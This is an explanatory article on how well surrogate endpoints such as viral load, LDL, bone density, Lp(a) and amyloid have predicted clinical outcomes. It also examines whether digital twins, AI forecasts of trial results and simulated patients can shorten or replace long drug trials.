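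Stijven and Gilbert then tested what would reduce that uncertainty. The 95% interval around the 0.88 ran from 0.34 to 0.95. When they cut the random variation within each trial to a quarter, as if the trials had been four times as large, the interval narrowed only to between 0.43 and 0.93. When they included each trial three times, making 24, it narrowed to between 0.78 and 0.93. The copies add no real information, but they show that the uncertainty comes mainly from the small number of trials, which better analysis cannot increase.

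No amount of data can show how one patient would have fared both with and without the treatment. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore build a surrogate for the worst case that the data allow. If the data do not rule out that the marker improves in the people the treatment harms, their method gives the marker little or no weight. The method can also adapt a surrogate to another population, such as one with a different mix of ages, by assuming that similar patients would respond in the same way in both populations. Because of this assumption, it cannot show that a surrogate is reliable for a drug that works differently.

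For a new mechanism, the alternative to another long trial is a causal argument. Fleming and Powers say this argument requires a thorough understanding of how the disease harms patients, how much of the drug's intended effect the marker captures, and what else the drug does. In 2012 they thought researchers could rarely know enough to make it. AI could improve understanding of all three, and it might well have flagged torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure as a danger, since that effect is measurable within weeks. It would have more trouble identifying harmful effects that nobody had thought to measure or that appear only after years.

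Researchers could find out how far to trust such arguments by asking an AI system to predict the results of long trials of new mechanisms. Old trials are a poor test if the system has already read their results. For trials still under way, researchers would have to record the system's predictions now and could check them only when the trials ended.

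## How surrogate endpoints have performed in practice

Researchers have used long trials to test several surrogate endpoints against the outcomes they stood for. Some surrogates have shortened follow-up by years for many drugs, while others led doctors to prescribe drugs that didn't help patients or killed them.

### HIV viral load

Viral load, the amount of HIV in a millilitre of blood, is probably the most successful surrogate in medicine. In 1997, the ACTG 320 trial compared three drugs with two in 1,156 people with advanced infection. The third drug, indinavir, suppressed the virus much further. Over a median of 38 weeks, 6% of patients on three drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those on two. FDA scientists found the same link between viral load and illness in other trials, and the agency began to accept viral load as evidence for approval. A company could get provisional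 approval with 24 weeks of data and full approval with 48.

Using viral load as the endpoint saved little time at first, because people with advanced HIV fell ill quickly. It saves far more now that treatment works. In START, a large trial reported in 2015, people who began treatment immediately had 0.6 serious illnesses or deaths per 100 person-years. At that rate, a trial with 5,000 participants would have to run for about 23 years (117,000 person-years) to show that a new drug reduces such events by a fifth. Without viral load, companies could hardly have tested most of today's HIV drugs.

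The CD4 cell count, the other standard HIV marker, has been less reliable. Two trials tested interleukin-2, a protein that makes immune cells multiply, in a total of 5,806 people already on HIV drugs. Over about seven years, interleukin-2 raised CD4 counts in both trials without reducing the virus, but adding it prevented no more infections or deaths than HIV drugs alone.

### LDL cholesterol

Evidence for LDL cholesterol as a surrogate endpoint built up gradually. In 1984, a seven-year trial in 3,806 men showed that cholestyramine, an early cholesterol drug, reduced heart attacks and coronary deaths by 19%. In 1987, the FDA approved lovastatin, the first statin, because it lowered LDL. The first proof that a statin saves lives came seven years after that approval, in 1994, when simvastatin reduced deaths by 30% among 4,444 people with heart disease. By 2010, researchers had pooled 26 statin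 trials with 170,000 participants and found that major heart attacks, strokes and similar events fell by 22% for each 39 mg/dL reduction in LDL.

The FDA now approves drugs based on this relationship. Ezetimibe, which blocks the absorption of cholesterol in the gut, went on sale in 2002. Only in 2014 did a trial in 18,144 people show that it prevents heart attacks. In July 2026 the agency approved enlicitide, the first pill to block PCSK9, the protein that evolocumab also blocks. In two trials with a total of 3,207 participants, it lowered LDL by 56% and 59% after 24 weeks, but no outcome trial has reported results yet. In an interview with Campbell (2026), *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, the London cardiologist Kausik Ray argues that this evidence is enough, because lowering LDL by five different pathways has reduced cardiovascular events. By the rule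 from the statin trials, someone whose LDL falls from 100 to 43 mg/dL would have about 31% less risk.

The rule derived from statin trials predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. In the FOURIER trial, evolocumab lowered median LDL from 92 to 30 mg/dL, which by that rule should have reduced cardiovascular events by about a third. The actual reduction was 16% in the first year and 25% after that, probably because the statin trials lasted longer.

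LDL has also failed outright as a surrogate endpoint. Evacetrapib belongs to the same class as torcetrapib, which raised blood pressure and deaths. In a trial of 12,092 people, evacetrapib lowered LDL by 31%, but after 26 months 12.9% of those taking it had had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 12.8% on placebo. Another drug in the class, anacetrapib, did reduce coronary events, by 9% over four years. Campbell describes a trial of about 426 people that compares a newer drug in the class, obicetrapib, with an established drug by their effect on LDL after 84 days. Given the record of the class, a larger fall in LDL on obicetrapib would be weak evidence that it prevents more heart attacks.

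### Bone density and fractures

Researchers have measured bone mineral density since the late 1960s. In 2013, the SABRE project set out to have the FDA qualify it as a surrogate endpoint, which would let any company use it for a stated purpose without justifying it again. Dennis Black and colleagues published the project's main analysis in 2020, using data on 91,779 participants in 23 placebo-controlled trials. A drug's effect on hip density after two years explained 73% of the variation between trials in its effect on spinal fractures, but only 41% for hip fractures. Depending on the type of fracture, a drug had to raise hip density by 1.4% to 3.2% more than placebo before the researchers could be confident that it prevented fractures.

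The FDA qualified the marker on 19 December 2025. The project took seven years to assemble and analyse data that already existed, and nearly six more to get a decision, all of which could have been shortened. The Institute for Progress calls the project the most advanced effort under a programme that Congress set up in 2016, and counts only four other surrogate endpoints on the way to qualification.

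A bone-density trial needs two years and far fewer people than a typical fracture trial, which needs three to five years and 10,000 people or more. If a drug raised hip density by 5% more than placebo, and individual changes varied by about 4 percentage points, about 210 participants would give 90% power to show that the effect exceeds even the highest threshold. The FDA would still want safety data on many more people, normally at least 1,500 for a long-term drug. At the recruitment pace of the VESALIUS-CV trial, enrolling 1,500 people takes less than four months and enrolling 10,000 takes two years, so enrolling fewer people would save about as much time as shortening follow-up.

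Denser bone is not always stronger. In a four-year trial published in 1990, sodium fluoride raised the density of the lower spine by 35% in women with osteoporosis. The women on fluoride had about as many new spinal fractures as those on placebo, but three times as many fractures elsewhere. Fluoride changes the bone mineral itself and can make it brittle. A company testing a drug that builds bone in a new way would therefore still need to count fractures.

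### The heart-rhythm drugs in CAST

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors gave such patients drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives.

The organisers of CAST first tried the drugs on each patient and randomly assigned only those in whom the extra beats largely disappeared, so everyone in the comparison had already shown the desired effect on the marker. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed harmless extra beats but could also set off fatal rhythms. Schwitzer (2026), in *What we can learn from “slam dunk” trials that failed*, calls CAST a case study in the limitations of surrogate endpoints.

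The trial began in 1987, and its organisers stopped this part of it in April 1989. In less than two years, it ended a practice that had seemed too sensible to need testing. Measuring the clinical endpoint took little time here because the harm was common and came early.

### Lp(a)HORIZON

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a cholesterol-carrying particle similar to LDL but with an extra protein attached. About one person in five has a high level. The drug pelacarsen blocks the genetic message from which the body makes the extra protein. *What's on the HORIZON with Lp(a)* (Blaha, 2026) cites phase 2 results published in January 2020. Novartis went on to run an outcome trial, but it might have applied for approval soon after the phase 2 results if regulators had accepted Lp(a) as a surrogate.

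*Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events* (Campbell, 2026) describes a trial in which investigators at 797 sites in 42 countries assigned 8,350 people to monthly injections of pelacarsen or placebo between December 2019 and July 2022. All had high Lp(a) and had already had a heart attack, a stroke or symptoms of narrowed leg arteries. The main outcome was cardiovascular death, heart attack, stroke or an urgent procedure to reopen a coronary artery. Novartis (2026) gives the number of patients as 8,323 because the analysis left a few people out.

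According to epocrates, the trial was to continue until 993 events had occurred, with at least two and a half years of follow-up and an expected length of about six years. Novartis had expected results in 2025, but events came slowly. In early 2025 the company moved the date to the first half of 2026, according to MedPath's *Novartis Extends Timeline for Pelacarsen Phase 3 Cardiovascular Trial to 2026*, and by June 2026 Blaha's slides listed results for the second half of the year. Novartis announced on 4 September that the drug had failed, and Steven Nissen of the Cleveland Clinic presented the full results on 7 November.

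| | Pelacarsen | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Median Lp(a) after 12 months | 64.4 nmol/L | 233.4 nmol/L |
| Patients with a main-outcome event | 511 (12.3%) | 503 (12.1%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Stopped treatment early | 35.1% | 18.3% |

Novartis's drug lowered Lp(a) by 78%, but the hazard ratio for the main outcome was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.15) over a median of 4.7 years. No subgroup benefited. Nissen told CNN that cardiologists had "uniformly expected" a good result, according to CP24's *A promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors* (2026). Novartis has abandoned the drug.

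#### Why Lp(a) looked causal

The evidence that Lp(a) causes heart attacks was much stronger than an ordinary correlation. Genes determine about 90% of a person's level, and diet and exercise hardly change it. Because parents pass on their gene variants at random, people who inherit a high level resemble a randomly assigned group and should, on average, smoke and eat much as other people do. Researchers call studies that use this random inheritance *Mendelian randomisation*. People with the highest levels are two to four times as likely to have a heart attack as people with the lowest, and the genetic studies indicated that Lp(a) itself was responsible. The same method had been right about PCSK9. People who inherit a weak version of its gene have low LDL and little heart disease, and drugs that block the protein prevent heart attacks.

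But inherited differences in Lp(a) last for life, while pelacarsen lowered it for under five years in people with an average age of 60. To estimate the effect of shorter treatment from the genetic data, researchers used experience with LDL, where a few years of treatment achieve only part of the benefit of a lifelong low level. On that basis, Stephen Burgess and colleagues estimated in 2018 that Lp(a) would have to fall by about 100 mg/dL to match the usual benefit of a 39 mg/dL fall in LDL. Another estimate, cited by epocrates, was that lowering Lp(a) by 50 mg/dL for five years might prevent 20% of events, although the fall needed could be anywhere from 27 to 138 mg/dL.

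Pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by about 75 mg/dL. This figure is approximate because the two units used for Lp(a) do not convert exactly. By Burgess's estimate, that reduction should have prevented about 17% of events, but the trial's confidence interval excludes any reduction in events greater than 10%.

#### Competing explanations

Poor adherence cannot explain the whole gap. More than a third of the patients on pelacarsen stopped treatment early, often because of flu-like or injection-site reactions. Even if all of them had stopped on the first day, a true effect of 20% would still have been measured as about 13%, which is outside the interval. Under the same extreme assumption, a true effect of 17% would have been measured as 11%, only just outside it.

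Treatment may also have come too late. In SMC España's *Presentan los resultados fallidos del primer ensayo clínico* (2026), the cardiologist Almudena Castro Conde distinguishes being born with high Lp(a) from lowering it at 60, after fatty deposits have formed. She thinks genetics is more useful for ruling out targets than for choosing them. The trial's investigators also suggest that a few years of lower Lp(a) may not give the benefit of a lifelong low level. If so, a trial in younger people might succeed, but it would take much longer because they have few heart attacks.

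The patients were also very well treated, with a median LDL of 65 mg/dL at the start and 78% taking high-dose statins, which may have left little for a second drug to prevent. Ray still considers Lp(a) a cause of heart disease but concludes that it cannot behave like LDL. He suggests that it may make existing deposits more likely to rupture and matter most when other risks are uncontrolled. That would undermine the conversion from LDL used in the forecasts.

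European Biotechnology's *Novartis’ Lp(a) drug misses Phase 3 endpoint* raises the question of whether Lp(a) is the wrong target or needs to fall further. Patients who started with at least 90 mg/dL would have had larger absolute falls, yet their hazard ratio was 1.00, which is some evidence that a larger dose would not help. Outcome trials are under way for three other drugs, two of which have lowered Lp(a) by more than 90% and one by about 85%. These drugs differ chemically from pelacarsen, the Novartis drug, so their trials can also show whether some unknown effect of pelacarsen cancelled a benefit.

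More than eight million people worldwide have both heart disease and high Lp(a), according to MedPath. Nineteen of the 4,166 people given pelacarsen had anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, compared with none on placebo. If a million patients had taken the drug because it lowered Lp(a), about 4,600 might have had anaphylaxis without benefiting from it.

Schwitzer quotes a *STAT News* article that presents this failure, and that of a Novo Nordisk drug targeting the inflammatory protein IL-6, as a warning to anyone who expects AI to cure every disease. An AI system might have been less confident than the cardiologists, because estimating a drug's short-term effect from lifelong genetic effects was a visible weak point. But before this trial, nobody had data on how a drug that specifically lowers Lp(a) affects the risk of heart attack, and better analysis of the genetic studies could not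 have supplied those data.

### Amyloid removal in Alzheimer's disease

In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it removed amyloid from the brain. Two trials of identical design had given conflicting results on whether it slowed the disease, and several earlier drugs aimed at amyloid had failed. Three of the agency's advisers resigned over the decision. The Institute for Progress reports that the drug cost $56,000 a year and that Medicare, the US health programme for older people, restricted payment for it. Its maker, Biogen, discontinued the drug in 2024 without completing the trial meant to confirm its benefit.

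Later antibodies have given clearer results. The table compares four trials in people with early symptoms. Amyloid is measured in *centiloids*, a scale on which 0 is typical of a healthy young brain and 100 is typical of Alzheimer's dementia. Doctors rated memory and daily functioning on an 18-point scale, the CDR-SB.

| Drug | Participants | Length | Amyloid removed, compared with placebo | Decline avoided, compared with placebo |
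|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gantenerumab, second trial | 980 | 116 weeks | 56 centiloids | 0.19 points (could be chance) |
| Lecanemab | 1,795 | 78 weeks | 59 centiloids | 0.45 points |
| Gantenerumab, first trial | 985 | 116 weeks | 66 centiloids | 0.31 points (could be chance) |
| Donanemab | 1,736 | 76 weeks | 86 centiloids | 0.70 points |

Donanemab removed the most amyloid and slowed decline the most, as one would expect if amyloid removal were a real surrogate. But the pattern depends mainly on that one drug. Lecanemab slowed decline more than twice as much as gantenerumab did in gantenerumab's second trial, though the two drugs removed nearly the same amount of amyloid. Many doctors also doubt that patients or their families would notice a difference of half a point, and all these drugs can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain.

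Longer follow-up suggests that the benefit lasts. In 2025, Eli Lilly reported three-year results for donanemab. People who took it from the start were 27% less likely to move to a more severe stage of the disease than people who switched to it from placebo after a year and a half. These results do not show that removing amyloid prevents dementia, which the trial of donanemab in people without symptoms will test better.

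Amyloid has so far saved little time as a surrogate endpoint for Alzheimer's disease. The FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 because it removed amyloid, and full approval six months later because it slowed decline in a trial that followed each patient for only 18 months. Using amyloid as the endpoint could save much more time in prevention trials, where decline takes many years to appear, but the evidence for the surrogate is weakest there.

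### Late-stage cancer in NHS-Galleri

Cancer screening trials normally take about a decade to show how many deaths screening prevents. NHS-Galleri, a trial of a blood test for around 50 types of cancer, used an endpoint that could be measured sooner, the number of cancers diagnosed at stage 3 or 4. More than 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 in England gave three annual blood samples. Laboratories ran the Galleri test on samples from half the participants, while the other half had only the usual screening.

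The NHS-Galleri team reports that the trial missed its main goal because the two groups had similar numbers of stage 3 and 4 cancers. However, among 12 cancers that doctors often find late, there were 9% fewer stage 4 diagnoses in the first round, 22% fewer in the second and 26% fewer in the third. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* gives a reduction of 14% over the whole trial.

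The choice of endpoint may partly explain the result. If the test finds a cancer at stage 3 that doctors would otherwise have found at stage 4, the patient may live longer, but the combined count of stage 3 and 4 cancers stays the same. The tested group did have more stage 3 cancers, especially in the first round. Charles Swanton, who helped lead the trial, considers the fall in stage 4 cancers clinically meaningful because patients do so much worse once a cancer has spread.

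In Pulse's *Blood test to detect 50 types of cancer fails*, Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research says that secondary results cannot make up for a trial missing its main endpoint. He also calls a shift to diagnosis at earlier stages an unreliable surrogate, since a test can find early cancers that would never have caused harm. Doctors diagnosed 3,637 cancers in the tested group and 3,400 in the control group. If the extra 237 would have been diagnosed later anyway, the control group's total should catch up. If the gap persists for years, some of the extra cancers were probably harmless. The researchers plan to repeat the analysis with another 12 months of data.

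An earlier trial gives reason for caution. UKCTOCS, a British trial of ovarian cancer screening with more than 200,000 women, reported in 2021 after a median follow-up of 16 years. One of its two screening methods reduced stage 4 diagnoses by 25% and raised stage 1 diagnoses by 47%, but did not reduce deaths from ovarian cancer. Galleri may do better because it covers many cancers, some of which respond better to early treatment. The Galleri trial team expects to analyse cancer deaths in a few years, and the surrogate has so far not shortened the wait to find out whether the test saves lives.

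### The record of accelerated approval

The largest body of evidence comes from US drug regulation. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created *accelerated approval*, which allows a company to sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial.

In 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined the results for 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved in this way between 2013 and 2017, so that each had at least five years of follow-up.

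| Status after a median of 6.3 years | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still unresolved | 7 | 15% |

Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46, or 43%. The FDA converted more than 20 to regular approval because it often accepts a second surrogate as confirmation. It converted 48 uses between 2013 and 2023, 19 of them because patients lived longer and 21 because their tumours took longer to grow. Over the same period, the typical time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years, while the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years.

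Finding out whether a drug approved on a surrogate endpoint works can take many years. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. By 2019, a trial in 1,700 women had shown that it did not work, but the agency did not withdraw it until 2023. In 2022, government auditors counted 104 accelerated approvals, for all diseases, whose confirmatory trials were incomplete, and a third of those trials were past their planned completion date. A law passed later that year allows the FDA to require a company to start the confirmatory trial before approval.

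Reviews of the surrogates themselves are also discouraging. In 2015, Vinay Prasad and colleagues collected 65 published estimates of how well cancer surrogates track overall survival across trials. About half of the correlations were weak (0.7 or below), and fewer than a quarter were strong. For chronic diseases other than cancer, the 2024 review found strong evidence for only three of 37 markers. The Institute for Progress argues that the FDA misapplies its standards by requiring a demanding review of new surrogates while letting old ones remain in use because it accepted them in the past.

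### The case for using imperfect surrogates

Defenders of surrogates point out that patients also die while waiting for a drug. About 50,000 Americans died of AIDS in 1995. By 1997, after the new drug combinations had come into use, annual deaths had fallen by more than half. A rule that required two more years of follow-up would have led to many thousands more deaths. For patients with a fatal disease and no other treatment, a drug with an even chance of working may be worth taking.

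The cancer figures can also be read as supporting surrogate endpoints. For every drug use with a confirmed benefit, there were 1.3 without one, but patients got the useful drugs about two to four years earlier. Some of the uses without a confirmed benefit may also work, since seven cases were unresolved and survival is hard to compare when patients in the control group later receive the same drug. This trade-off is much better for people with months to live than for healthy people who would take a drug for decades.

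Long trials also deter companies from starting to develop drugs. The Institute for Progress estimates that each additional year can cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because the patent continues to run. The US government issues vouchers that shorten an FDA review by four to six months, which puts a market price on a small part of this delay. Companies routinely pay more than $100 million for a voucher, or roughly $20 million for each month saved. Because long trials steer investment away from diseases that progress slowly, surrogates may matter most for drugs that nobody would otherwise develop, a benefit that can't be measured by counting approved drugs.

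Companies also have a reason to prefer a weak surrogate to none. The Institute for Progress notes that cancer drugs usually stay on the market, and insurers keep paying for them, even after later trials fail to show longer survival. A company whose drug was approved on a surrogate therefore has little to gain from a quick and decisive confirmatory trial.

### When a surrogate can be trusted

| Marker | Time to measure it | Time to see the outcome | Result of outcome trials |
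|---|---|---|---|
| HIV viral load | 24–48 weeks | Under a year in 1997, decades now | Fewer cases of AIDS and deaths |
| LDL cholesterol | 12–24 weeks | 2–7 years | Fewer heart attacks with most types of drug |
| Hip bone density | 2 years | 3–5 years | Fewer fractures with most types of drug |
| Extra heartbeats | Weeks | 10 months | More deaths |
| Lp(a) | 12 months or less | 4.7 years | No change |
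| Amyloid | About 18 months | About 18 months | Slightly slower decline with two drugs |
| Late-stage cancer | 3 years | Several more years | Not yet known |

Viral load, LDL and bone density became accepted as surrogates through outcome trials of several kinds of drug. There was strong evidence that extra heartbeats and Lp(a) predicted disease, and good genetic evidence that Lp(a) caused it, but no trial had shown that lowering either with a drug helped patients. Whether such trials had shown a benefit separates these successes from these failures better than how plausible the biology seemed or how much data existed.

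Even proven markers were misleading for evacetrapib and sodium fluoride, which improved them in unusual ways. Enlicitide blocks the same protein as evolocumab, which prevents heart attacks, so there is good reason to expect that enlicitide does too, although the exact size of its effect is uncertain.

A developer with a new mechanism can still shorten the wait by starting its outcome trial early, in parallel with other developers' trials. The companies behind the other three Lp(a) drugs started their outcome trials before pelacarsen's results were available. If one of those drugs works, cardiologists will learn this years sooner than if the companies had tested them one after another.

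## Whether simulated patients can replace trials

Companies use computer models of patients to make real trials more precise, to forecast which trials will fail, and in a few cases to replace a trial. Only replacing the trial removes the years of follow-up, and so far this has worked mainly for processes that last hours or days.

### Predicting how each participant would do

People with Alzheimer's disease decline at very different rates, which makes it hard to see whether a drug has slowed the decline. Some of this variation is predictable from age, genes and early test scores, so a model trained on the control groups of past trials can estimate, before treatment starts, how each new participant would do without the drug. Companies often call this estimate the patient's *digital twin*. Investigators still assign people at random and measure everyone's real outcome, but they adjust for the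 predictions when they compare the groups.

Suppose that one participant loses 8 points on a memory test and another loses 2. If the model predicted losses of 7 and 3, it has explained most of the difference between them, and an effect of one or two points becomes easier to detect. Yang (2026), in *Digital Twins for Clinical Development*, gives the general rule, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes within each group:

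Variance of the estimated effect ≈ (1 − ρ²) × variance without predictions

The number of participants needed falls by the same proportion. The table applies the rule to an invented trial that would otherwise need 1,600 people, recruits 100 a month and follows each for 18 months.

| Correlation | Participants saved | Participants needed | Recruitment | Follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
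| No predictions | 0% | 1,600 | 16 months | 18 months | 34 months |
| 0.3 | 9% | 1,456 | 15 months | 18 months | 33 months |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1,200 | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 49% | 816 | 8 months | 18 months | 26 months |
| 0.9 | 81% | 304 | 3 months | 18 months | 21 months |

In practice, the gains have been at the lower end of the range. Yang cites a reanalysis of AWARE, an Alzheimer's trial, in which the predictions reduced the unexplained variance by 9% to 15%, equivalent to a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 between predicted and actual outcomes. *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (2020) estimates that another Alzheimer's trial could have enrolled 20% fewer people. Planners need to know the correlation in advance, and *Enhancing Longitudinal Clinical Trial Efficiency with Digital Twins* (2024) recommends measuring it in patients who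 resemble those in the planned trial and whose data were not used to train the model. If the trial has two main outcomes, it has to be large enough for both.

The organisers could also use the extra precision to stop earlier. If the gap between the groups grows steadily and the variation between patients stays the same, a correlation of 0.5 would let a trial of 1,600 people detect the difference after 15.6 months instead of 18. But this saves little time, and the trial would not measure what happens in the last ten weeks.

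Regulators have accepted this use because a bad model does little harm. The predictions use only information collected before treatment, so random assignment spreads their errors evenly between the groups. A poor model wastes effort but does not make a useless drug look effective. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency endorsed one version, called PROCOVA, for phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes, such as scores on a memory test. Yang considers PROCOVA consistent with the FDA's 2023 guidance on adjusting for patients' characteristics. The European opinion does not cover trials that count heart attacks or deaths, which often need the longest follow-up.

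Yang also describes models that predict participants' remaining measurements. Partway through a trial, the company fills in the missing results many times, runs the planned analysis on each version and counts how often the drug succeeds. It can then start preparing the next trial sooner, which shortens the pause between the two. Yang warns that such forecasts are "scenarios, not data", so they cannot prove that the drug works.

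### Trials without a control group

*Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials* (2026) goes further and uses predictions in place of a control group, with case studies in Huntington's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control movement. This design lets every patient receive the drug. It could also make a trial possible for a rare, fatal disease with too few patients to form a control group.

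Without a real control group, an error in the model becomes an error in the result. If better care means that patients now decline 10% more slowly than those in the old data, a useless drug will appear to slow the disease by 10%. Enrolling more patients does not reduce this error, and Yang points out that nobody can detect it from the trial's own data. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI, and the principles it issued with the European Medicines Agency in 2026, describe how companies should justify a model for a particular use, but neither endorses a specific kind of digital twin.

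Removing the control group does not shorten follow-up either, because investigators still have to observe the treated patients for as long as the outcome takes to appear.

### Forecasting which trials will fail

BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, simulates patients who meet a trial's entry criteria and tests a model of the drug on them. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results were known. By October it had been right in five of six cases, according to the Reuters story published by KSL as *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. Its best call was that del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, would fail. Novartis, whose chief executive had predicted sales of $5 billion a year, lost $30 billion in market value when the trial failed. BioinvestGPT also correctly predicted success for two vaccines and poor results for two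 heart drugs. Its one mistake was to predict that pelacarsen would work, according to a fuller edition of the story, Beasley's *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (2026).

Six forecasts are very weak evidence of forecasting skill. Someone tossing a coin would get at least five right 11% of the time. Coin-tossing is also too easy a standard, because people who follow drug development know which diseases and types of drug tend to fail. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time would get at least five of six right 42% of the time. It would take about 40 forecasts to distinguish, with 80% power, a forecaster who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time.

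Beasley also reported that BioinvestGPT predicted Biogen's drug litifilimab would fail in two phase 3 trials in systemic lupus, an autoimmune disease that can damage many organs. Biogen then announced on 3 December that both trials had missed their main goal. They had enrolled more than 1,100 people, according to *Biogen’s closely watched lupus drug delivers mixed results in late-stage trials* (Bell, 2026). Both tested the same drug in the same disease, so the two predictions are better counted as one, which makes six right out of seven, a score that coin flips would match or beat 6% of the time.

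The forecast was also an easy one to make. Diana Gallagher of Biogen had told Reuters that regulators had approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, and that an AI relying on past data could tend to predict failure. Biogen says that patients on placebo improved more than they had in phase 2. Their improvement depends partly on who enrols and how doctors score the disease, so a simulation of the body might miss it. Litifilimab did succeed in a third trial, in a form of lupus that affects the skin.

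Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *CT Open*. They asked AI systems about 554 trials that had no public results before a set cutoff date, and had a person check 50 of the trials for earlier leaks. Most questions were about whether a treatment would do significantly better than its comparator on a particular outcome. Guessing would score 50%. The best language-model systems scored 72% on the first set of trials and 74% on the second, while the best simple statistical models scored 64% and 68%.

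Performance was also unstable. On questions about whether a trial would meet an endpoint, GPT-5 scored 78% on the first set and 58% on the second. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also ran the models after the trial results had come out. CT Open has since started live rounds, in which anyone can enter forecasts before the results appear. The first round closed to entries on 31 May 2026.

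Wang and colleagues found that giving a model the results of similar completed trials often improved its forecasts slightly, while giving it animal and observational studies made them worse. That fits Teslo's view that better models need data from human trials. OpenAI and the start-up Babylon Biosciences have been training language models to spot drugs likely to miss their main endpoint, according to Fierce Biotech's *With fine-tuned AI models, OpenAI, Babylon aim to predict clinical trial successes*.

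A model's high score on past trials may overstate how well it can predict new ones. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a model that ranked approved drugs above unapproved ones about 80% of the time. One of its most useful inputs was the outcome of each drug's trials, which nobody knows when deciding whether to run them.

#### What a good forecast would save

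Suppose that companies plan 100 phase 3 trials, of which 58 would succeed, about the average rate across all diseases. A forecaster correctly predicts the results of 74% of the trials that would succeed and 74% of those that would fail. If the companies cancelled every trial predicted to fail, they would avoid 31 of the 42 failures, and the success rate would rise from 58% to 80%. But they would also cancel 15 trials of drugs that work. The other 43 working drugs would need as much follow-up as before, so the forecasts would save years mainly for companies that test their candidates one after another.

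Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, which sells trial simulations, argues that the industry should try to run fewer trials that fail. He told Reuters that by 2027 to 2029 it may no longer be ethical to expose patients to a trial that will probably fail. If forecasts were as accurate as those in CT Open, acting on that principle would deny patients about a quarter of the drugs that work. It would also make the forecasts harder to check, because nobody finds out whether a cancelled trial would have succeeded.

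### The case for replacing the trial

Engineers test many designs on a computer before they build anything. Yang describes companies that now simulate a data centre's power and cooling before construction. Simulators can also be used to rehearse procedures, as NASA did for the Apollo 13 crew's recovery after an oxygen tank exploded in 1970. If researchers understood the body as well as engineers understand a cooling system, they could simulate ten years of treatment in an afternoon.

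Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is the best-known advocate of this approach. In a 2025 interview with the American programme *60 Minutes*, he said that AI might help end disease within about a decade. He has long wanted to build a *virtual cell*, a simulation accurate enough for biologists to do most of their searching on a computer and use the laboratory to confirm what they find.

Researchers have made progress towards such models. In 2012, Jonathan Karr and colleagues simulated a whole bacterium with 525 genes, although simulating one cell division took about ten hours, roughly as long as the real bacterium needs. More recent virtual cells learn from data instead. In 2025 the Arc Institute in California released State, a model trained partly on more than 100 million cells that researchers had exposed to drugs or altered genetically. It predicts how the activity of a cell's genes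 will change in response to such interventions. Tests published the same year showed that several earlier models of this kind predicted the effects of altering genes no better than very simple formulas.

The model Delphi-2M predicts a patient's risk of more than 1,000 diseases, up to 20 years ahead. It learned from the health records of 400,000 people in Britain and still worked reasonably well when tested on 1.9 million people in Denmark.

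The best argument for simulating slow diseases is that they consist of fast steps. Amyloid builds up over decades because the brain makes slightly more of it each day than it clears. In 2010 researchers measured how fast living people make and clear it, within 36 hours. If every important step can be measured that quickly, a computer could add up the steps without anyone having to wait 20 years.

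### Why slow processes are hard to simulate

Small errors in measuring fast steps can become very large over 20 years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a brain makes 100 units of amyloid a day and clears 99, so 7,300 units build up over 20 years. If the measurement of clearance is off by just 1%, the 20-year prediction could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the true amount. Researchers can correct the model with brain scans taken years apart, but then they are using data on the slow process.

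A model can also leave out a step that matters only later, and short experiments would not reveal the omission because the model would match their results well. Jet engine makers have a similar problem with slow wear, but sensors send them data from every flight, so they soon learn when a prediction is wrong. Developers of a model that predicts the course of dementia over ten years would wait ten years for the same correction.

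Existing records can supply some of the missing years. Developers can withhold the last ten years of a long cohort study and test the model's predictions against them. This is a fair test of how well the model predicts the usual course of a disease. It is a much weaker test of how well the model predicts the effects of a drug that works in a new way, since nobody in the cohort took it. For example, Delphi-2M can estimate a person's risk of a heart attack under ordinary care, but its training records contain no data on drugs that did not exist when the records were made.

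BioinvestGPT discovered such a gap in its simulation of pelacarsen only after the drug's trial had failed. The company's co-founder Bragi Lovetrue told Reuters that "we got the mechanism wrong", because the simulation had ignored inherited differences in the size of the lipoprotein. The company's new explanation may be correct, but it too needs testing in patients.

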